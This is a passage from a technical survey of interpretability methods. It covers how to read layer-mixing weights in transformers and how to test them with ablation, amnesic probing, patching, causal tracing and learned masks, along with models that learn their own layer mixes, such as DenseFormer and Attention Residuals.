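To ablate a layer in the mix, the analyst keeps the fitted probe and its weights, replaces that layer's state with its average over many tokens (or with zeros), and records how much the probe's confidence falls. Unlike in the redundancy check, the analyst does not refit the probe or the weights, so a layer can matter to this probe even if a refitted one would do just as well without it.

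With a linear probe, the effect follows from a formula. Replacing layer l's state with its average h̄_l lowers the probe's score for a label by

γ s_l w·(h_l − h̄_l).

The typical size of this term is the standard deviation of γ s_l (w·h_l), the same quantity that corrects a layer's contribution for scale. The weights alone therefore rank the layers correctly only if w·h_l varies by a similar amount at every layer.

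Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, tested how well several kinds of layer score predict the effects of removal. LAYA is an output module for image classifiers that computes new layer weights for every image. Vessio compared its weights with those of a scalar mix and with gradient methods such as integrated gradients, which multiplies each entry of a layer's state by the average gradient of the prediction along a straight path from zero to that state. For each image, he masked one layer at a time in the output module, recorded the fall in confidence, and calculated the rank correlation between these falls and the layer scores. The averages were:

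| Layer score | Clothing (3 layers) | Objects (3 layers) | Painting styles (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar-mix weights | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| LAYA's own weights | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The table is not a fair test of scalar-mix weights, because Vessio scored every method on the LAYA classifier and the scalar-mix weights came from a different one. On the clothing and object tasks, training also adapted the image network to its output module, so the two classifiers' layers would have differed too. On painting styles, where the network was a frozen vision transformer, the scalar-mix classifier was slightly more accurate than LAYA (80.8% against 79.7%). Its weights may describe its own behaviour much better than they describe LAYA's.

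The results with three layers are also not very informative. Three layers have only six possible orders, so the correlation for one image can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. On the object task, LAYA put almost all its weight on the last layer. A method that ranks the most important layer first and guesses the order of the other two would average 0.75, which makes the scalar mix's 0.90 less impressive. The painting task is closest to ordinary layer mixing, and even integrated gradients reached only 0.43 on it. Removing the layer with the largest scalar-mix weight lowered LAYA's confidence by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.58 for the layer that LAYA weighted most.

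Integrated gradients had an advantage in this test because very little computation lies between the mix and the prediction. If the prediction were a linear function of the mix, the gradient would be constant, and gradient times state would equal the effect of setting the layer to zero. The two are no longer equal when many layers lie between a state and the output.

### Erasing a property while the network runs

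Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a way to test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from one layer's states.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses. For a direction θ, each state h becomes h − θ(θ·h)/‖θ‖².
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until no classifier beats guessing the commonest label by more than one point.
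4. Let the network continue from the altered states and measure its output.

Removing many directions can harm a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the part after the erasure, to check whether losing the property explained the damage.

They first erased properties from the last layer of BERT-base and measured how often the model predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so the unaltered model was right about 94% of the time.

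| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.085 with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few for a precise estimate, but the phrase result clearly shows that a property can be readable at a layer and unused from that layer on. The result for dependencies is much weaker evidence than it looks, because erasure removed nearly the whole state and random removal did almost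 as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues then erased each property at every layer, which is close to a direct test of published mixing weights. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in BERT's earlier layers. With the word visible, however, erasing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than random removal did. Erasing entities also did the most damage there (31 points). With the word hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, and entities at layer 4.

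These findings are compatible with treating the weights as evidence of readability. BERT may well make parts of speech readable early and still need them at layer 11. When the word is visible, the model only has to repeat it, but that is harder from a state that no longer separates nouns from verbs. The networks also differed, since Tenney and colleagues worked mainly with BERT-large. The erasure results do refute the further claim that parts of speech matter to BERT mainly in its early layers.

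Elazar and colleagues overstate what erasure shows when they write that it reveals which layers are "actually responsible for processing properties". If erasing a property after layer 11 hurts performance, the later layers depend on it, but the property may have been in the hidden state, unchanged, since layer 2.

A small effect at an early layer is also hard to interpret, because later layers can rebuild the property. With the word visible, probes on later layers lost 6 to 13 points when the researchers erased part-of-speech information in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when they erased it in a higher layer. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and the other tokens may still hold the information.

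#### The choice of directions and tokens

An erasure can have no effect because it removes the wrong directions. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT stores grammatical number in different directions for nouns and for verbs. Erasing the noun's directions at the noun damaged BERT's choice of verb, but erasing the verb's directions there did not. The reverse was true at the verb's position. Removing directions learned from nouns and verbs together had an effect at the noun but little at the verb. A probe trained on a mixture of word types, as many probes are, can therefore be accurate and still supply directions that the network hardly uses at some positions.

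Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to the noun to find which layers pass on its grammatical number. Blocking it in any single layer had practically no effect. Blocking the verb position's direct attention to the noun in layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and blocking every token's attention to the noun in layers 2 to 8 lowered it by up to 40 points. So most of the information travels through other words, over several layers. A plot of single-layer effects would have stayed close to zero even though the network depends heavily on this transfer.

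This movement between tokens may also explain why gradient methods seem to fail in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). The paper measured, at each layer of BERT, how much a hidden word depended on the word that determines its form. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the hidden word is "do", which must agree with "pictures". The paper's own method zeroes what one word sends to the others through attention. Its layer scores had a correlation of 0.65 with how well a probe could tell singular from plural at the hidden word. The scores from three gradient methods had correlations between −0.86 and −0.97.

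The paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers. But a gradient taken at "pictures" measures how much the output still depends on that word's state. That dependence should fall as information about grammatical number moves to the verb's position, while the probe's score at the verb's position should rise. The gradient and the probe's score would then move in opposite directions even if both were accurate. An analyst comparing mixing weights with gradients has to take both from the same token.

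The effect of an ablation can also depend on the label. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a state into a short list of features, on the small language model Pythia-70M. When they removed the "plural" features from a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs. Removing "singular" features from singular subjects worked less well, so they infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. They also found that some of the features the model places on plural nouns have no effect on the verb. Larger Gemma and Llama models gave similar results.

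### Patching updates between paired inputs

Erasure shows how long a property stays in use. To find the layer that writes it, the analyst needs two inputs that differ only in the property, such as "those sheep near the river" and "that sheep near the river". The analyst runs the network on both and stores the updates, then runs it on the first input again with one layer's update at "sheep" copied from the second. All later layers continue as normal. Let D be the score of "drinks" minus the score of "drink". The effect of patching layer k is

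E_k = (D_patched − D_first) / (D_second − D_first).

If D is −3 for "those sheep", 2 for "that sheep" and 0 after patching, then patching raises D by 3 out of a full difference of 5, an effect of 60%.

It is important to patch the update, not the state. In the "sheep" network, patching the state after any of layers 3 to 7 changes the verb, but patching the update changes it only at layer 3.

Meng, Bau and colleagues measured both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, damages the input instead of using a second sentence. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually stopped the model from predicting that answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run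 with one internal vector restored to its original value.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject recovered at most 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contributions recovered at most 1.6. The feed-forward parts in the middle layers thus seem to add most of the information that the model retrieves about the subject.

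In a further test that supports this, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the feed-forward parts at that token to their values from the noisy run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Early states therefore matter because later feed-forward parts process them. Holding attention to its noisy values produced no such difference.

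The evidence points to a range of layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that in practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, such as five or ten, which blurs the profile. Averaging over facts blurs it further. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the effect for many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that the average suggests. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

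The next layer may partly cancel even a correctly located update. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of layer updates on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and a minimum of −0.4. If the updates are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means each layer cancels a fifth of what the previous layer wrote. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

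Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer fully cancels some directions in a layer's update and reinforces others. A probe on layer 4's update might therefore detect a property that layer 5 immediately removes. Patching avoids this error because the later layers still run, so the output reflects only what survives them. But the next layer may also cancel part of a patched change before it reaches the output. When the researchers made a layer's update stronger or weaker, the next layer adjusted its cancellation to match.

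### How ablation can understate a layer's role

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a related problem with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured each layer's importance for recalling facts by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's most likely next word. The total effect is the change in that score when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the rest of the network respond.

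For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added much more to the right answer's score than before. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the most likely word's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

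Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's score. Ablating it makes a later attention layer add 0.8 more than usual and the feed-forward parts subtract 0.5 less. The score then falls by only 0.7, about a third of the layer's direct contribution. A small ablation effect therefore isn't enough to show that a layer's large mixing weight is misleading. Ablating the layer while holding later layers to their original outputs gives its direct effect. Ablating the suspected backup layer as well shows whether it was compensating.

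Ablation can also give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Setting an output to zero does this, as does adding noise to the embeddings (Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the embeddings' standard deviation). A large effect may then come more from the unusual input than from the loss of the property. McGrath and colleagues instead inserted outputs from 15 other prompts, each realistic on its own. The results varied greatly from one replacement to another, so they had to average over many. Paired sentences keep the change small, but they still produce a combination that no real sentence would, in which one layer's update describes a singular noun while every earlier layer describes a plural one.

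### Tracing compared with editing

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, changing that layer's parameters should be a good way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on their 652 facts. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, rewrote the fact at that layer.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

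The result for ROME alone is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. That objection does not apply to the other methods, whose success depended less on the choice of layer. Tracing was almost useless for predicting which of their edits would work, too.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates over many others, so a fact can be editable at layers that did not store it. If the weights peak at layer 8, a successful edit there is therefore poor evidence that the network originally wrote the property at that layer, and it does not confirm the peak unless the same edit fails at other layers. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as evidence about where a model carries factual information.

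### Learning weights from interventions

Gradient descent can also learn scores that depend on what the network uses. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every part of a network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, a learned score S. At each training step they draw a random budget k and turn the scores into a mask,

α_i = σ(S_i + c),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is the number that makes the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each part then outputs α_i times its normal value plus 1 − α_i times its value on a paired input. Training adjusts the scores so that the network keeps its original answer.

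With a budget of 1, the mask looks much like the weights of a scalar mix, but it acts inside the running network. A part therefore gets a high score only if the network's own output depends on it. Training does not raise a part's score for holding information that a probe can read but the network ignores.

On a public benchmark for finding the parts behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked parts intact, measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains, and averages over different numbers of parts. Arora and colleagues point out that this measure favours large sets of parts. On a second measure, which favours small sets, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better. The learned ranking agreed fairly well with patching one part at a time. The weaker gradient methods disagreed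 with it much more about feed-forward blocks than about attention heads.

Redundancy can make these scores ambiguous, as it does for mixing weights. The scores also rank parts for one set of paired inputs, so they provide no information about properties that do not differ within the pairs.

### A worked case with 12 layers

Suppose an analyst studies how a 12-layer pre-norm model chooses between "drink" and "drinks" after nouns like "sheep". The analyst fits a scalar mix on the noun's states, patches the noun's updates between "those" and "that" sentences, and erases number from the noun's state after each layer. The invented results are:

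| Layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Effective weight on the update | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Effect of patching the update | 2% | 46% | 34% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Accuracy lost through erasure (points) | 1 | 17 | 38 | 38 | 37 | 36 | 21 | 1 |

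The remaining weight is on layers 0 to 2 (0.03 in total) and layers 11 and 12 (0.05), where patching and erasure have no effect.

Swapping layer 8's update changes almost nothing, which suggests that the model doesn't compute number there, although many analysts would conclude from the weights alone that it does. Repeating the patch with the later layers held to their original outputs would test whether one of them compensated for the swap.

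The claim that layers 4 and 5 write grammatical number into the noun's state still holds. But if most of the effect comes from their attention parts, they copied the number from "those" or "that" rather than computing it. The patching effects add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some of the information reaches the verb without passing through the noun.

Erasing information about number from the state after layer 8 lowers accuracy by 36 points, so the state contains this information and later layers use it. But erasing it after layer 5, 6 or 7 lowers accuracy by about the same amount, so layer 8 is not special in this respect. The drop is smaller after layer 4 because layer 5 has not yet added its part of the information. The drop is 21 points after layer 9 and 1 point after layer 10, which suggests that layers 9 and 10 are the ones that use the information. Accuracy need not fall in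 proportion to the information lost, so these figures do not show how much each of the two layers uses.

Suppose removing layer 8 from the mix lowers the probe's confidence more than removing any other layer, but a probe refitted without layer 8 is just as accurate. The analyst can then conclude that the original probe relies on layer 8, but that another probe wouldn't have to.

The effective weights help explain the peak. The mix includes the updates of layers 4 and 5 at 0.94 and 0.89 of full strength, but layer 8's update at only 0.52. The peak corresponds to the drop from 0.52 to 0.25 at layer 9, whose update may interfere with the probe. The weights are compatible with the patching results but could not have replaced them, because layer 3 adds almost no information about number yet has a higher effective weight than layer 4 or 5.

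## Reading mixing weights that are part of the model itself

When a network learns to mix its own layers during training, each mixing weight sets how much of an earlier layer's output enters a later layer's input. The weights are therefore direct evidence of which layers feed which, though how to read them depends on what each weight multiplies.

Each layer that reads from earlier ones has its own list of weights. A 12-layer network with one mix per layer has 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 weights. Researchers usually plot them as a triangular grid, with a row for each reading layer and a column for each source.

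### Fixed weights over updates and over running sums

Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, built a model called ELC-BERT for a competition in training language models on small amounts of text. The input to layer n is

x_n = α_{n,0} u_0 + α_{n,1} u_1 + … + α_{n,n−1} u_{n−1},

where u_0 is the embedding, u_i is the output of layer i, and the weights in each row come from a softmax. A layer's output does not include its input, so the weights multiply separate updates. In an ordinary transformer, every weight in this formula would be 1.

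DenseFormer, which Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, introduced, adds a mix after every layer:

y_l = α_{l,0} h_0 + α_{l,1} h_1 + … + α_{l,l} h_l.

h_0 is the embedding, and h_l is the state that layer l computes from the previous mix, y_{l−1}. The weights don't go through a softmax, so they can be negative. Training starts with a weight of 1 on the newest state and 0 on the others, so the network begins as a standard transformer. This only works if h_l contains the layer's input as well as its update, so DenseFormer mixes running sums.

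An update can therefore reach a later layer by several routes. If E_l(k) is the total weight of layer k's update in the mix y_l, then

E_l(k) = α_{l,k} + Σ_{j=k+1}^{l} α_{l,j} E_{j−1}(k).

Layer 1's update enters y_2 with a total weight of α_{2,1} + α_{2,2} α_{1,1}. If α_{1,1} and α_{2,2} are 1 and α_{2,1} is 0, the update arrives at full strength, even though the plot shows a zero for layer 1. Changing α_{2,1} to −0.5 halves the update's strength, but the plot then shows a negative number. In ELC-BERT, by contrast, a weight near zero means that the reading layer gets almost none of that layer's output directly.

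### The roles assigned to ELC-BERT's layers

Charpentier and Samuel plotted the weights of a 12-layer version of ELC-BERT that scales every layer's output to length 1. They explain in a footnote that the weights of the other versions are hard to interpret because the outputs differ in size. The plotted version was not one of their competition entries. It started training with equal weights, so the differences between the plotted weights are learned.

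The first five layers gave the embedding a high weight, and Charpentier and Samuel suggest that these layers focus on surface information. Layers 6 to 10 almost ignored the embedding and layers 1 to 3. Each drew mainly on the three layers before it and on layers 4 and 5. They suggest that this group focuses more on linguistic features. In layer 12, the embedding had the third-highest weight, which they think helps the model recover surface information before it predicts a word.

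The plot is the only evidence for these roles, and no intervention supports them. The nearest thing to a test is the MSGS benchmark, which measures whether a model relies on linguistic or surface features when both fit its training examples. Higher scores mean more reliance on linguistic features. The plotted version scored −0.13, compared with −0.26 for the larger competition entry and −0.42 for the same kind of model without layer weights. These scores describe whole networks, so they do not show which layers handle which features.

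A layer that does grammatical work could also have a high weight on the embedding. To work out that "sheep" is plural in "those sheep", the layer first has to identify the word "those", and the embedding is the most direct source of that information. To test the proposed roles, an analyst could remove the embedding from the inputs of layers 2 to 5 and check whether performance drops more on tasks about surface features than on tasks about grammar.

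### Small weights in DenseFormer

Pagliardini and colleagues trained DenseFormers with 48 and 72 layers on web text, using three random seeds. The weight patterns were very consistent across seeds and similar at both depths. The newest state and the few before it had high weights. The embedding had positive weights in the earlier layers and negative weights in the later ones. Near the end of the network, a group of layers had high weights on all the earlier layers in the group.

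They suggest that the last layers subtract the current word to make room for predicting the next one. Their evidence is that the mixed states were similar to the embedding in early layers and much less similar near the end. But giving a vector a negative weight makes the mix less similar to that vector whatever the subtraction is for, so the drop is weak evidence for their explanation.

Most of the weights were small, so Pagliardini and colleagues tested the effect of removing them. They set the smallest weights to zero in a DenseFormer trained with all its connections, without retraining it, and measured perplexity. Perplexity rose sharply once they removed more than about 15% of the weights. A 48-layer DenseFormer has 1,224 mixing weights, so 15% would be about 184.

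They also trained 48-layer networks that lacked most of the connections from the start:

| Connections available during training | Share removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a standard transformer | – | 18.61 |
| From the last four layers and the embedding | 84% | 18.28 |
| From every layer, but only into the final output | 96% | 18.33 |
| From every fourth layer, into every fifth layer | 95% | 17.87 |
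| All | 0% | 17.84 |

Keeping the last four layers and the embedding preserves most of the positions where weights are usually large, but it gave only 43% of the full improvement over a standard transformer. A regular pattern with 5% of the connections gave 96% of that improvement. Weight size was therefore a poor guide to which connections are worth having.

The two experiments also answer different questions. A network can learn to do without most connections, but one that has trained with all of them depends on many of its small weights. This may be because a small weight on a state with a large norm can still contribute a lot. It may also be because two small weights of opposite sign on neighbouring states can isolate what one layer added, and removing only one of them leaves an unwanted copy of the whole running sum. Pagliardini and colleagues do not compare removing the smallest weights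 with removing the same number at random, so the result does not show how much less the small weights matter than the large ones.

### Attention over earlier updates

In ELC-BERT and DenseFormer, the weights are the same for every token once training ends. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, proposed a design that computes them for each token. It counts each attention part and each feed-forward part as a layer. The input to layer l is

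x_l = Σ_{i=0}^{l−1} α_{l,i} u_i, where α_{l,i} = exp(q_l · norm(u_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_l · norm(u_j)).

The sources are again the embedding and the separate updates. The query vector q_l is a learned parameter of the reading layer and starts at zero, so all the weights start out equal. The function norm puts every update on the same scale before the comparison, so long updates don't get high weights just because of their length. But the mix uses the original updates, so a source's contribution still depends on its length, and an analyst has to correct for that.

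Storing every update takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. It adds up the updates within a group of neighbouring layers and mixes the group totals. Each group has six layers in the Kimi Team's model with 48 billion parameters, and eight in the large model described in the technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). A weight on a group applies equally to all its layers, so it cannot show which of them the reading layer needs.

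The Kimi Team averaged the weights over tokens in a smaller model with 16 attention and 16 feed-forward layers. Each layer gave the most weight to the layer just before it, with some exceptions that reached further back. The embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention layers. Feed-forward layers relied more on recent updates, and attention layers drew on a wider range. The Kimi Team considers this consistent with attention moving information between layers while feed-forward layers work locally, but did not test this by changing the trained model's weights.

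In one of its training experiments, the model's loss was 1.737 with access to all earlier updates, compared with 1.766 for a standard transformer. With access only to the last eight updates and the embedding, the loss was 1.764, so almost all of the improvement disappeared. As in DenseFormer, the largest weights were mostly on nearby layers, but the model also needed distant ones.

The Kimi Team also reports that some layers get high weights whatever the input. It compares them with the "attention sinks" in ordinary attention, where some tokens get high attention regardless of the text. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a layer has to distribute the full weight among its sources even if it uses little from any of them. A high weight that hardly changes between inputs may therefore be a default.

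### Sharper weights over updates

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, compared weights over running sums with weights over updates in a 28-layer model. In the deep layers, the largest weight was about 0.2 over running sums and about 0.6 over updates. They call the first result routing collapse. Neighbouring running sums are nearly the same vector, so they get nearly the same score and the softmax cannot separate them. A flat row in such a network may therefore reflect the similarity of the sources. (Luo and colleagues call the weights near-uniform, but with 28 sources equal weights would be about 0.04.)

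Luo and colleagues attribute the running sums to the Kimi Team's design, but that design's formula uses separate updates, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) also describe it as using separate updates. Luo and colleagues wrote their own version because, they report, the original code was not public. With about a billion parameters, their version had a perplexity of 31.8, worse than a standard transformer's 29.7. That result should not count against the Kimi Team's design, which has done better than a standard transformer in other tests.

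Their own design also differs in a second way. It keeps the ordinary running sum and adds the mix of updates to it:

x_l = h + Σ_i α_{l,i} u_i, where h is the running sum.

Every update is already in h with a weight of 1, so its total weight is 1 + α_{l,i}. An update with a learned weight of 0.6 enters at 1.6, and one with a learned weight of zero still enters at 1. The plot therefore looks much more selective than the layer's actual input. The improvement in perplexity, to 29.1, may come from keeping the running sum as well as from mixing updates.

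In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) also keep the running sum, but add a memory from which each layer can retrieve earlier updates. In a model with 400 million parameters, changing only what the memory stores, from updates to running sums, raised perplexity by 0.33. Removing the memory, which leaves a standard transformer, raised it by 0.78. This is better evidence that separate updates are more useful sources, and González-Martínez and colleagues likewise suspect that the running sums are too redundant.

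The simplest form of the memory stores each update u_i with a vector k_i, and a layer with query q retrieves Σ_i (k_i · q) u_i. There is no list of weights to plot, but an analyst can calculate the total weight of an update as 1 + k_i · q. The main version adjusts what it stores to reduce interference between updates, so the weight of one update also depends on the others in the memory.

The ablations in both papers compare networks trained in different ways, so they show which design predicts text better, but not which earlier layers a particular trained network relies on.

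### Different layers for different parts of the vector

A single weight per source gives every entry of the reading layer's input vector the same mix. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), Luo, Cai and Hu tested whether one mix suits all entries, using networks that mix separate updates. They cut each trained query into four slices and calculated the weights that each slice would have produced alone. The average KL divergence between these weights and the shared ones was 0.27 in a model with 100 million parameters and 0.70 in one with a billion. Random queries of the same length gave 0.04 and 0.10, so most of the divergence was learned.

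Luo and colleagues then trained networks in which each slice of the vector has its own weights. In the largest network, a slice's weight on a source differed from the average over slices by up to 0.28. The differences were similar on a separate set of texts (a correlation of 0.77), so they were not due to the particular sample. Luo and colleagues leave open what information each slice picks up.

The Kimi Team concluded that the best mix is largely the same for the whole vector, because giving 16 slices their own weights raised the loss of its block version from 1.746 to 1.752. Luo and colleagues also got worse results with 16 slices than with one in their main experiments, but slightly better results with four or eight. The higher loss with 16 slices is therefore weak evidence that all the slices work best with the same layers. A weight of 0.3 on layer 3 could mean that the whole vector draws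 moderately on that layer, or that a few parts of it draw heavily on it and the rest hardly at all.

### Removing connections from a trained network

In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) ran the most direct test of whether these weights show what a trained network relies on. He used a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with the block version of Attention Residuals. The model had to look up a value in a short list, such as the colour next to a name, and choose it from four options. Javadov set the weights for one kind of source at a time to zero, scaled up the remaining weights so that they still summed to one, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. A fall of 0.7 roughly halves the probability.

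| Source | Average weight, attention | Fall when removed | Average weight, feed-forward | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current source | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward parts, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current source but about five times the effect. Nearly all of that effect came from the first third of the network. The older blocks mattered mainly to attention in the last third. The previous block had some weight everywhere but no detectable effect.

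As a control, Javadov loaded a standard transformer into the same software, which assigned its mixing weights by a fixed formula. The current source got an average weight of 0.84, and the other sources split the rest equally. A plot of these weights would show a strong bias toward recent layers, even though the network had learned none of the weights.

The mismatch between weight and effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. The weights are averages over all layers, whereas the embedding's effect came from a few early layers, where its weight may have been much higher. Removing a source also increases the weights of the others. When the current source, with a weight of 0.603, is removed, the remaining weights grow about two and a half times, which could itself do damage.

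The previous block's result also has a possible explanation. The standard transformer ran almost unchanged with most of its weight on the current source, which suggests that this source holds the whole running sum in Javadov's software. If so, the previous block's contribution still reaches the reading layer after its own weight is removed. Javadov notes that his ablations test reliance on a path, and that other paths may carry the same information. He tested one trained model on one artificial task, and it answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Even so, the embedding result is large enough to show that average weights can give the wrong order of importance.

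### From routing to function

"Layer 30 reads from layer 3" is a claim about routing. It means that part of layer 30's input comes directly from layer 3. In a network that mixes updates, a large weight is good evidence for this, unless layer 3's update is unusually short. In a network that mixes running sums, the analyst first has to calculate the total weight on layer 3's update. Layer 30 may still ignore what it receives, so the analyst should also remove the connection and measure the effect on the output. Even if the weight is near zero, layer 30 may depend on layer 3 through the layers in between.

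The weight is much weaker evidence for a claim about function, such as "layer 3 computes syntax." Suppose the "sheep" network mixed separate updates, and layer 8 gave layer 3's update a weight of 0.5. That update might encode that "sheep" is plural, that sheep are animals, and where the word appears in the sentence. The weight applies to the whole update, so we can't tell from it which part layer 8 used.

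To test the claim, the analyst can replace layer 3's update in the "those sheep" sentence with its update from the "that sheep" sentence, as before, but only in layer 8's mix. In Attention Residuals, the mixing weights depend on the updates, so the analyst should hold the weights at their original values. If the model now prefers "drinks", layer 8 was using information about grammatical number from layer 3.

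A second replacement, from "those deer near the river", tests whether the effect is specific to number. It changes the animal but not the number, so the model should still prefer "drink". Together, the two results would support the claim that layer 3 supplies grammatical number to layer 8. However, layer 3 may only have copied the number from "those". A claim about syntax in general would need similar tests on other constructions.
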